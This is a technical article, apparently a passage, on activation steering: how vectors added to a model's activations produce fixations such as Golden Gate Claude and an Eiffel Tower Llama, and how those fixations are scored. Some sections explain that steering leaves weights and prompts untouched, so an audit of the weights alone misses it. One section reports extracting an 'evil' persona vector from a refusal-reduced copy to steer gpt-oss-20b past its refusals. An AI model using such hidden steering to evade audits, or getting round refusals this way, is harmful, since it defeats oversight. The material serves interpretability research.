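# Activation steering and fixated behaviour in chat models: how it is produced, measured and detected

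## What fixation is and what activation steering does

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. It leaves the instructions and the weights, the numbers set in training and reused in every run, unchanged. Researchers mostly use steering to push a model towards a tone, a trait or a subject. A hard enough push towards a subject can make the model return to it in answer to almost anything.

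The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that was online for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had produced this behaviour by finding the model's internal pattern for the bridge and strengthening it, not by giving the model a hidden instruction.

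### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020), and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program around the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. The numbers computed as the text passes through the layers are called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which are the same for every text, activations change with the text and exist only while the model processes it.

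Most steering work relies on the picture of how a transformer computes set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so after layer 20 the vector is the starting vector plus twenty layers' contributions. Anything added stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

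Layers also move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how each position draws on its own vector and those of earlier positions, and how the vector that leaves the last layer determines the next token. A change to one token's vector can therefore affect every later token but no earlier one.

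Training on raw text alone gives a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Golden Gate Claude started from a chat model, the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using at the time, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Chat training creates the expectation that an answer will address the request, and a fixation is a failure to meet it. In most products, the operator also puts a system prompt before the conversation. This is a block of instructions that users normally do not see, and the model processes it as tokens, like the rest of the conversation.

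### The addition

The basic operation fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. The steering vector v has the same number of entries and points towards the concept or behaviour that the researcher wants. The steering strength α is a single number. The program replaces h with h′, and the remaining layers continue from h′. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on tools for the Qwen models, explains that a positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers usually get v either by subtracting the average activations on one set of examples from the average on another, or by taking a direction from a dictionary of features that a separate network has learned.

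The usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations can make it talk about bridges is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving the activations along a direction strengthens that concept in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples. It also cautions that even if a direction turns refusals on and off, the model may represent refusal elsewhere too, and the direction may capture only part of it.

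Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands, and a token in a question about tax had h = (2, 1, 0). Let the bridge direction be v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. We can measure how much "bridge" the token carries by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the results, which gives 0.6. Steering with α = 5 adds αv = (0, 3, 4), so h′ = (2, 4, 4) and the measure rises to 5.6. It would rise by exactly 5 for any other h too, because steering adds the same vector whatever the text is about, and this is how a bridge gets into an answer about tax.

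The first entry, which carries the tax question in this toy example, is still 2. But layers rescale the vector before they work on it, so the entry's effect depends on its size relative to the vector's length. Before steering it was 2 out of 2.24, or 0.89. At α = 5 it is 2 out of 6, or 0.33. At α = 100 the vector is (2, 61, 80) and the ratio is 0.02, so almost nothing of the question is left. Real models use vectors with far more than three entries, but the example shows why steering strength has a usable range, with no visible effect below it and nonsense above.

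The equation does not specify where to add the vector, and practice varies. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added αv on every token at layer 40, halfway through the network. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. *Steering Awareness* (2025) added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the layers and only on the last token of the prompt, so it could affect the rest of the answer only through attention. The choice of tokens matters for fixation in particular. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, steering at successive positions can influence predictions throughout a response, whereas the effect of a single addition has to persist. The same paper also notes that the effect of a fixed vector varies with the activations it is added to and with how later layers process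 the result.

Steering does not change the model's weights, so once the program stops adding αv, a new conversation is unaffected. If the program stops partway through a conversation, earlier steering can still influence later replies. The model continues to process the sentences it has already written about the bridge. Many programs also store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and these still include the effect of steering until the program recomputes them.

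### Instructions, weights, activations

Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by changing the model's activations. It said that it had not asked the model to play-act, added a system prompt telling it to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuned it on extra data. Someone can change a chat model's behaviour through its prompt, its weights or its activations, and these three methods differ most in what an inspector can find afterwards.

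| Place of change | What someone does | What an inspector can find | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes text into the system prompt or a message | The text, given access to the full input | When the text leaves the input |
| Weights | Trains the model further | Weights that differ from the earlier copy, with no label for what the difference does | When someone restores the old weights or trains the habit away |
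| Activations | Runs code that adds αv | Ordinary text and ordinary weights; the code, the stored vector and the shifted activations, if the inspector can reach the running system | When the code stops adding |

So an auditor who received only the weights behind a steered model would have the unsteered model, and could test it for months without seeing the fixation.

The last two rows can overlap. In many models a layer ends by adding a constant vector, which is part of the weights. Anyone who wants to steer every token by the same αv can add it to that constant and save the file. The outputs are the same as under live steering, but the change is now stored in the weights, and an inspector can find it by comparing copies. Changes in different places can also be combined. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists as attractions of steering vectors that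 they need few resources, require modest amounts of data and work alongside prompting. If a habit has two causes, it will survive the removal of either one.

Some writers also use "steering" to refer to prompting. The table depends on the narrower usage in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), where steering means adding vectors to the residual stream while the model runs.

### When a habit counts as a fixation

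The vocabulary for the behaviour itself is looser. In its summary of the research, Anthropic called the altered Claude "effectively obsessed" with the bridge. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) an automated judge described a steered model as "completely fixated" on the word "problem", in a run where the text was already coming apart. Four tests separate the cases. A chat model has a fixation on a topic if

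- the topic appears in answers to requests that have nothing to do with it,
- it recurs from turn to turn,
- the text around it stays coherent, and
- it survives a request to stop.

A model that meets the other conditions already has a fixation. Continuing after a request to stop is a stricter standard, and many demonstrations never tested it.

There is good, if informal, evidence that Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in response to unrelated requests. Anthropic reports that when a user asked about its physical form, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying, as it usually would, that an AI model has none. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking for pet pelican names, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The recipe he got for chocolate-covered pretzels included the assurance that "the bridge will remain accessible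 for pedestrians". These anecdotes do not give a rate. Measuring one requires a list of unrelated requests, a count of how many answers mention the topic, and the same count for the unsteered model, since ordinary answers sometimes mention bridges too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* makes this kind of comparison cleanly. The researchers ran the same prompts with steering and without it (α = 0), and always took the model's most probable next token, which removes chance from the output, so any difference came from the steering.

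Nearly all published examples are single answers, so recurrence across turns is not well documented. *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a blog post from the UCSF Neuro AI Lab, a neurology group, likens the behaviour to perseveration, the clinical term for being stuck on a theme after the conversation has moved on, with grammar and fluency intact. The description is good, but it is weak evidence because the diagnosis came from another chatbot, Claude 3 Opus. The writer gave it examples he had picked from his own chats and from social media, presented as an interview with a patient.

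Coherence needs to be scored separately from topic. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses an automated judge to compare a steered continuation with an unsteered one and give two marks out of 100, one for movement towards the concept and one for how much of the original coherence is left. A fixated answer should score well on both. In the "problem" run, the unsteered model answered "What's on your mind?" with a bland line about functioning properly. As steering strength increased, the answers turned to problems users might have, then to legal problems and deadlines, then to the word "problem" itself. The judge noted severe loss of coherence at the higher strengths. Fixation appeared at intermediate strengths, between ordinary answers and incoherent ones.

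In the accounts of Golden Gate Claude from Anthropic, Willison and the San Francisco group, nobody asks the model to drop the subject. Such a request may fail when steering is applied to every token, because the program keeps adding αv while the model processes the words "please stop". Experiments are needed to show whether later layers can counteract the addition.

A model told to mention a bridge in every answer is not fixated if the user gave the instruction, because a fixation is unprompted. It does count as fixated if the operator put the instruction in the system prompt, because the user then sees exactly what a user of Golden Gate Claude saw. In that case, the cause is text that somebody can read and delete. A model that repeats one token endlessly does not count, because its output must be coherent to qualify as fixation. Steering too strongly usually produces this kind of repetition.

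An enthusiast persona is harder to distinguish from fixation. Bas and Novak steered towards personas such as vegan advocates and pirates, which have their own vocabulary and favourite topics. A vegan advocate who brings up animals when asked about dinner or shoes is in character. If it also brings them up in answers about tax returns and sorting algorithms, turn after turn, the persona has become a fixation. The distinction depends on how often this happens, and reasonable testers could set the threshold differently.

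A verbal tic that appears once in a thousand answers does not recur often enough to count as fixation, since a user who gets twenty answers has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. It is still a quirk, the wider term for a persistent, specific habit that the user did not ask for. A rare quirk can still be important, because a service that gives a million answers a day would produce it a thousand times daily. An auditor would have to collect about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

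Fixation on a topic is only one kind of quirk. Others concern manner, such as the odd capitalisation and double spacing among Bas and Novak's style cues, or disposition, such as neuroticism or a tendency to flatter. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, steered a model towards fear and asked it "How do you become an author?" With two of the steering methods, the answers still discussed getting published but sounded apprehensive. Because they stayed on topic, a test built on unrelated requests and a list of keywords would pass the model as normal. To catch a quirk of disposition, a tester has to know how the unsteered model would have answered the same question and have some idea of which trait to look for.

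## Turning up one concept inside a model

The steering equation h′ = h + αv needs a vector v for the chosen concept, which researchers have to find because a model's weights aren't labelled by concept. Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge vector with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. Training produces millions of candidate vectors without anyone choosing a concept in advance, and researchers then search them for the one they want.

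### Learning a dictionary of features

In the residual stream, a concept involves many entries, and an entry takes part in many concepts. Templeton and colleagues explain this with the superposition hypothesis. A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, but when D is large, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, though with some interference between them. An SAE is meant to recover these directions from the activations alone.

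To train one, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the residual-stream vector h of each token at one layer. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features, and rescaled the vectors so that their average squared length was D. The SAE processes each vector in two steps. First, an encoder computes an activation for every feature:

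fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in the residual stream, and this is what researchers add when they steer with a feature. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

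‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part is a penalty on every active feature, which makes the SAE sparse. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could halve a feature's penalty without changing the output, by halving its activation and doubling the length of its direction.

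A single direction of length 1 shows the effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose h contains an amount a of that direction and the SAE gives it an activation of f. The loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so an amount of 10 comes out as 7.5 and any amount below 2.5 comes out as zero. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also understates strong ones. This understatement is a known problem called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues think it significantly harms SAEs.

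The three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features did not capture up to about 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that were.

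### Finding and labelling one feature

Researchers cannot read through 12 million features, so they start the search from an example. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short text about a concept and listed the features most active on it. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top feature in the largest dictionary was number 31164353. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Any of the five could have seemed like the right feature based on this token alone.

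More examples help to separate them. The researchers often kept only the features active on every text in a set and discarded those also active on contrasting texts. They did the same with images, which were not part of the SAE's training data. When they removed the features that also responded to a picture of Taylor Swift, feature 31164353 ranked first for a picture of the bridge.

The labels usually come from another language model, which reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explain in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that a model can then use the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They also point out that this procedure tests only what makes a feature active, so the label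 is a guess about which inputs activate the feature and carries no information about what happens to the output when someone turns it up.

There is good evidence about which inputs activate the bridge feature (31164353). Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active. Almost all the strong activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. This shows that when the feature is strongly active, the text refers to the bridge. It was harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the text refers to the bridge. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation each time.

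A search for a concept's feature can also fail, even when the model knows the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. This method can therefore turn up the Golden Gate Bridge or the Eiffel Tower fairly easily, but a fixation on an obscure village would probably need a vector found by another method.

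Common concepts have the opposite problem, because a larger SAE may split them into several features. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Anyone using the largest SAE to turn up San Francisco has to pick one of the eleven or combine several.

### Clamping

Anthropic turned the bridge feature up by clamping it, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c on every token. The procedure has four steps:

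1. Run the model as far as the middle layer and take the vector h.
2. Pass h through the SAE to get the reconstruction ĥ, and record the error, h − ĥ.
3. Set the bridge feature's activation to c, leave all the others as they are, and decode again.
4. Add the recorded error to the new reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from the result.

Step 4 is needed because the SAE fails to capture much of h. If the program replaced h with the SAE's reconstruction, the model would lose that information even without steering.

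Only one term changes in all this, so the procedure comes down to one line. If d is the feature's direction, with length 1, and f is its natural activation, then

h′ = h + (c − f)d

In a text about tax, the bridge feature is inactive (f = 0), so clamping adds cd, the same as the steering equation with α = c. The results differ only where the feature is already active. Suppose c is 8.5 and a token about the bridge has a natural activation of 4. Adding 8.5 raises the activation to 12.5, whereas clamping adds 4.5 to bring it to 8.5. The difference matters more as a fixated answer goes on, because mentions of the bridge accumulate.

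Templeton and colleagues state their clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training text. They typically tried values between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They found that interesting results typically required values outside the natural range. They suspect this is because a real mention of the bridge activates several related features together, so a researcher who turns up only one has to push it harder to compensate.

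Smaller values can have subtle effects. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum changed Claude's advice on getting to a grocery store down the street from walking to walking across a bridge.

A steering vector can also be built with less work than training an SAE takes. Templeton and colleagues took seven SAE features that steered well and, for each one, built a contrast vector by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. They used only a handful of texts per concept and tuned the strengths by hand. Two of the contrast vectors steered about as well as the features. The other five, including those for secrecy and errors in code, did not produce useful steering. This is a weak test of contrast vectors, because it started from features already known to work and used so few texts. Templeton and colleagues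 expect that with more data such vectors could match or beat features, and they think an SAE is mainly valuable for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Golden Gate Claude

In October 2023 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find readable features in a very small language model with a single layer. It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial product until 21 May 2024, when the company published results for Claude 3 Sonnet. In one experiment in that paper, the researchers clamped feature 31164353, which represents the Golden Gate Bridge, to ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form. It replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

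The answer was useful evidence that the feature's label was correct and that the feature influences the model's output. The researchers had labelled the feature by looking at texts that mention the bridge, and they then turned it up in a conversation where it was naturally off. If the label had been wrong, or if the feature had merely accompanied mentions of the bridge, there would have been no reason for the model's description of itself to change in this way.

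Later the same week, Anthropic opened the steered model to the public for 24 hours. Visitors to its website could start a conversation by clicking a picture of the bridge, which appeared next to a warning that the model might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways. The company said it wanted people to see what its research on the inside of models could do.

Anthropic published much less about the demonstration than about the experiment in the paper. The announcement doesn't include the clamp value, so the public demonstration may or may not have used the factor of ten. Anthropic wrote that the bridge came up in replies to "most queries" in the announcement and "almost any query" in its research summary, but gave no count in either. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size and left the units off some of their plots, for safety and commercial reasons. Outsiders know that the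 feature came from the middle layer but not which layer that was, and they cannot convert "ten times the maximum" into a steering strength for another model.

Anthropic later tested how steering affects a model's general abilities, and reported a "sweet spot" at steering factors between −5 and 5, where those abilities did not decline significantly. If these factors are multiples of the maximum activation, as in the first paper, the bridge experiment used a factor well outside that range.

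### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Eighteen months after the demonstration, David Louapre of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, knew of no public reproduction. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) set out to make one that anyone could check. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with 32 layers, and chose the Eiffel Tower as the concept because he lives in Paris.

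He used SAEs that other researchers had published for this model, and searched them on Neuronpedia, a website for looking up and steering the features of open models. At layer 15, near the middle of the network, he found one feature that clearly stood for the tower, number 21576 out of 131,072. Neuronpedia lists it as active on 0.007% of tokens, about one in 14,000. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated its label, "Eiffel Tower". Its highest natural activation was 4.77, on the last part of the word "Eiffel" in a passage about the landmarks of Paris.

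Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose probability the feature's direction would raise most if the later layers were skipped. These tokens, which include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all have tiny weights and are unrelated to Paris. The direction therefore seems to depend on the later layers to produce talk about the tower, rather than directly making the word "Eiffel" more likely.

Louapre first tried plain addition, with the same vector on every token. To choose the strength, he measured the length of the residual-stream vectors and found that it grew roughly in step with the layer number, so a typical vector at layer 15 had a length of about 15. He then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost exactly as it did without steering. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower and its answers got worse, with an abrupt change around 7 to 9. At higher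 strengths, the tower disappeared again and the output turned into patterns such as "E E E E E". The best setting was 8.5, a little over half the typical length.

Even within this range, no single strength suited every prompt. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but when asked for business ideas it gave ordinary ones, with perhaps a hint of French food and culture. At 11, its business ideas clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower, but it answered "Who are you?" with repetitive gibberish. Someone testing only one of these prompts would have chosen 8 for the first or 11 for the second.

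Ronge and colleagues came to a similar view using open SAEs for the same family of models. They reproduced basic steering but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

Anthropic's figures look very different from Louapre's, as a common scale shows:

| Strength at layer 15 | As a share of the typical length | As a multiple of the feature's maximum | What Louapre observed |
|---|---|---|---|
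| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Below 1.0 | Almost no change |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.7 | Works on "Who are you?", no clear effect on business ideas |
| 8.5 | 0.57 | 1.8 | Best average result |
| 11 | 0.73 | 2.3 | Gibberish on "Who are you?", works on business ideas |
| Above 20 | Above 1.3 | Above 4.2 | Almost always gibberish |
| 47.7 | 3.2 | 10 | In the range of gibberish; the multiple in Anthropic's bridge experiment |

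Louapre writes that it is unclear how Anthropic could turn the feature up so high without breaking the model, and wonders whether Claude's greater size or a particularly suitable feature made the difference. The choice of unit could also explain much of it. In the Llama model, the feature's maximum is about a third of the vector's length, so ten times the maximum is more than three times that length. If the bridge feature's maximum in Claude was only a twentieth of the vector's length, ten times the maximum would be half the length, which is close to what worked for Louapre. Anthropic's paper does not give this ratio, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the two experiments disagree.

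The length also partly explains why the range has an upper end. As in the earlier example with three numbers, the effect depends on how much of the original remains after the later layers rescale the vector. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to an original vector of length 15. After rescaling, the original part keeps 87% of its size at a strength of 8.5, 81% at 11, 60% at 20 and 30% at 47.7. By this measure, responses to "Who are you?" broke down while four-fifths of the original remained, so the model does not fail simply because too little of the original is left. More likely, the combined vector is unlike anything the later layers processed in training, and this disrupts some prompts more than others.

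### Scoring a fixation

Louapre needed a number to compare settings with, and the obvious ones reward the wrong thing. A count of the word "Eiffel" would favour a model that writes nothing else, and a measure of fluency would favour the unsteered model. He adopted a scale from AxBench, a benchmark that had ranked steering with SAEs among the least effective methods. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, reads each answer and gives it three separate marks:

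- concept inclusion, for whether the answer refers to the Eiffel Tower,
- instruction following, for whether it is a reasonable response to the request,
- fluency, for whether it reads well.

Each mark is 0, 1 or 2. For concept inclusion, 0 means that the tower is absent, 1 that the reference is minimal or awkward, and 2 that it fits in naturally. An ordinary answer from the unsteered model should get 0 for concept inclusion and 2 for each of the other two marks, a simple average of 1.33. A steered answer that gets 1 on all three marks averages only 1. Maximising the simple average would therefore lead to a steering strength of zero.

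The harmonic mean avoids this. For marks c, i and f it is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it counts as zero if any of the marks is zero. The unsteered answer now scores 0. An answer with three 1s scores 1.0, and each 1 that becomes a 2 raises the score, first to 1.2, then to 1.5 and finally to 2.0. No other values are possible. An answer either fails at least one test outright and gets nothing, or it gets at least 1.0.

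Louapre's main comparison tested two versions of the same model on 400 general instructions from a public test set, with answers of up to 512 tokens. One version was steered at a strength of 8.5. The other was not steered, but had a system prompt that ordered it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. Its average combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model.

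The three averages make the steered model look better than it was. Putting them into the formula gives 1.00, more than twice the real score. But the formula applies to each answer separately, and the high marks often went to different answers. Many answers mentioned the tower but read badly, and many others read well without mentioning it.

The average combined score also limits how many answers can have passed all three tests. Every answer that passes scores at least 1.0, so an average of 0.44 means that at most 44% passed. At least 56% of the answers, or 224 of the 400, therefore scored zero on at least one test. The failure rate would be higher if the passing answers scored above 1.0, reaching 78% if they all scored the maximum of 2.0. That maximum also means that the plain instruction failed at most about 16% of the time. Near the end of his article, Louapre says that about 20% of prompts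 get a zero on at least one test. That figure cannot refer to this run, because a 20% failure rate would put the average at 0.8 or more.

Steering at a strength of 8.5 produced a coherent, relevant answer about the Eiffel Tower less than half the time, while a short instruction in the system prompt did so in at least five cases out of six. A product team that wanted a chatbot with a fixation would therefore use the instruction. However, Louapre had the impression that the prompted model mentioned the tower perfunctorily, without working it into the answer, a flaw the scores barely reflect.

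The judge's scores varied so much between prompts that the curve Louapre used to choose a strength of 8.5 was very noisy, even with 50 prompts at each strength. The comparison on 400 prompts is much more reliable, because at that size a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations is enough for statistical significance. The judge was also strict about the concept, and sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. Its scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with a simple search for "eiffel".

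Repetition was a more reliable warning sign. Louapre measured the share of three-word sequences in an answer that were repeats, which had a correlation of −0.9 with fluency. This share averaged 0.27 in the steered answers, and he considers anything above 0.2 a problem in short texts.

All the prompts were single requests. The scale covers two of the four tests for a fixation: whether the topic appears in unrelated answers and whether the text is coherent. It is still unknown whether the Eiffel Tower Llama would have returned to its subject over a long conversation, or dropped it when asked.

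### Attempts to widen the range

Louapre then tried clamping the feature at 8.5 to improve on plain addition. This increased concept inclusion, measured by both the judge's scores and the count of "eiffel", without harming fluency or instruction following. AxBench had found the opposite for Google's Gemma models, so the advantage may depend on the model or the concept.

Louapre also changed how the program picks each token. He lowered the temperature, which controls how often the program passes over the most probable token, from 1.0 to 0.5. He also added a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the answer. Repetition fell, and fluency and instruction following improved. The penalty applies to "Eiffel" as much as to any other word, but concept inclusion did not suffer, perhaps because one good mention is enough for full marks. Louapre introduced the two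 settings together, so we can't tell from his results how much each contributed. Neither setting changes the steering itself, but they make some of the damage less visible. A tester who looks for repetition as a sign of steering could therefore miss a steered model that runs with a penalty.

Louapre suspected that a natural mention of a landmark activates several features at once, so in his third attempt he steered with several together. He found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers. He excluded the eleven in the earliest and latest layers because he thought abstract concepts sit in the middle, which left eight. There were too many combinations of the eight steering strengths to test them all, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far, uses it to choose the next combination to test, and repeats.

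Steering with eight features worked barely better than steering with one. Fluency and instruction following rose a little, and concept inclusion fell slightly. Louapre says the scores may have been too noisy for the search to find the best combination, or the eight features may largely duplicate one another. He noticed that several of the same passages appear among the strongest examples for the features at layers 15 and 19, which supports the second explanation. If the features are duplicates, then Templeton and colleagues' explanation for the high clamp values, that a single feature is active without the features that usually accompany it, is less convincing for this model.

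Louapre has another, untested explanation for why clamping helped. Features elsewhere in the model may suppress the Eiffel Tower concept when it becomes too active, much as cells use negative feedback to limit a signal, and clamping may counteract them. He connects this idea with answers in which a model claims to be the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back. Other researchers have studied this kind of self-correction directly.

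Clamping could help only against suppression that starts in the layers before layer 15 and responds to the text. Steering does not change those layers, so they can respond to the tower only through the text, including the sentences that the steered model has already written. Any suppression in a later layer happens after the clamp, so the clamp cannot correct for it.

How clamping compares with plain addition also depends on how the clamp measures the feature. In Anthropic's procedure an activation is never below zero, so clamping at 8.5 adds at most 8.5. Any benefit over plain addition of 8.5 must therefore come from adding less where the tower feature is already active. A clamp that measures the raw amount of the direction in h, which can be negative, would add more than 8.5 when earlier layers have made that amount negative. Louapre proposes looking at the activations just before the model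 writes "No, actually I'm not" and checking whether any feature that becomes active there could be doing the suppressing.

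## Steering towards traits and habits

Louapre could steer towards the Eiffel Tower because other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Llama, and one of the features happened to match it. There may be no such feature for a habit like flattering users or writing everything in lower case. Researchers can instead build a contrast vector, which needs only examples with the habit and examples without it.

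### From paired examples to a vector

The method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of examples that match in everything except the habit.
2. Run the model on them and record the residual-stream vectors at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the answer.
3. Average the vectors from the examples with the habit, and do the same for those without it.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get v.
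5. Choose a steering strength α and add αv while the model writes.

*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives sample pairs of answers for flattery. In one pair, a user says their startup idea will revolutionise the industry. The flattering answer calls the user a visionary, while the other recommends a detailed business plan. In another, the user has solved a maths problem in an unusual way. The flattering answer calls the method genius, while the other suggests checking it.

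Suppose once more that the residual stream had only three numbers, and that the four answers gave these made-up activations:

| Request | Flattering answer | Plain answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | (5, 4, 3) | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Maths | (1, 6, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 3) |
| Average | (3, 5, 3) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 3) |

The contrast vector is v = (0, 4, 3). The first entry represents the subject, business or maths, and is zero because both answers in a pair share the same subject. The second represents praise, and averaging evens out the differences between pairs. The third could represent exclamation marks. If all the flattering answers have them and none of the plain ones do, subtraction can't separate them from flattery, so steering with v will produce both.

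This could easily happen. The two flattering samples from Ismail and colleagues open with "Absolutely!" and "Incredible!", and the plain ones have no exclamation marks. Their method avoids this problem by putting both answers into every prompt and changing only the last line, "I choose (A)" or "I choose (B)". But the flattering answer is (A) in their template and in all their samples, so the vector may partly represent the difference between the letters A and B. Their test compares the probabilities of the two letters, so it would not reveal this. They also tested only the next token, in GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019.

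The length of a contrast vector determines what a steering strength of 1 means. Adding v = (0, 4, 3) to the average plain answer, (3, 1, 0), gives the average flattering answer, (3, 5, 3), so a strength of 1 matches the typical gap between the two sets. If the researcher first rescales v to length 1, the same push needs a strength of 5. Papers use both conventions, so their strengths are often not comparable. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by stating strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations. Louapre's best setting was 0.57 on that scale.

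The method grew out of activation addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Ismail and colleagues, activation addition contrasted prompts such as "love" and "hate". Contrastive activation addition, introduced in 2024, averaged the differences over many pairs of examples and added the result across tokens. Averaging removes accidental differences between examples but keeps any difference that appears in every pair.

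### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand for each trait is slow. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the work and called the results persona vectors. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering at the Source*. Each trait has 20 questions likely to bring it out and five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt induces the trait and the other suppresses it. The model answers every question under every prompt, which gives 200 answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add that a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and that only answers above a threshold on both go into the averages. A language model can also write the prompts, as GPT-5 did for two of the traits that Izawa and colleagues studied, so a person has to supply little more than a description of the trait.

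The procedure fails if the model refuses to write its own examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, would not produce examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". They extracted the vector from a publicly available version that had been further trained to refuse less, then added it to the original model. The average score for evil reached 62 out of 100. Refusing to write examples therefore does not protect a model against steering if a more compliant version of it exists.

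The directions also seem to form before chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from copies of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, saved throughout its initial training on raw text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), yet they still steered the finished chat model. Vectors for humour developed much later than those for evil. Chat training evidently didn't create these traits, and steering can bring out characters that the model learned to imitate before it was trained as an assistant.

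### Measuring a trait with its own vector

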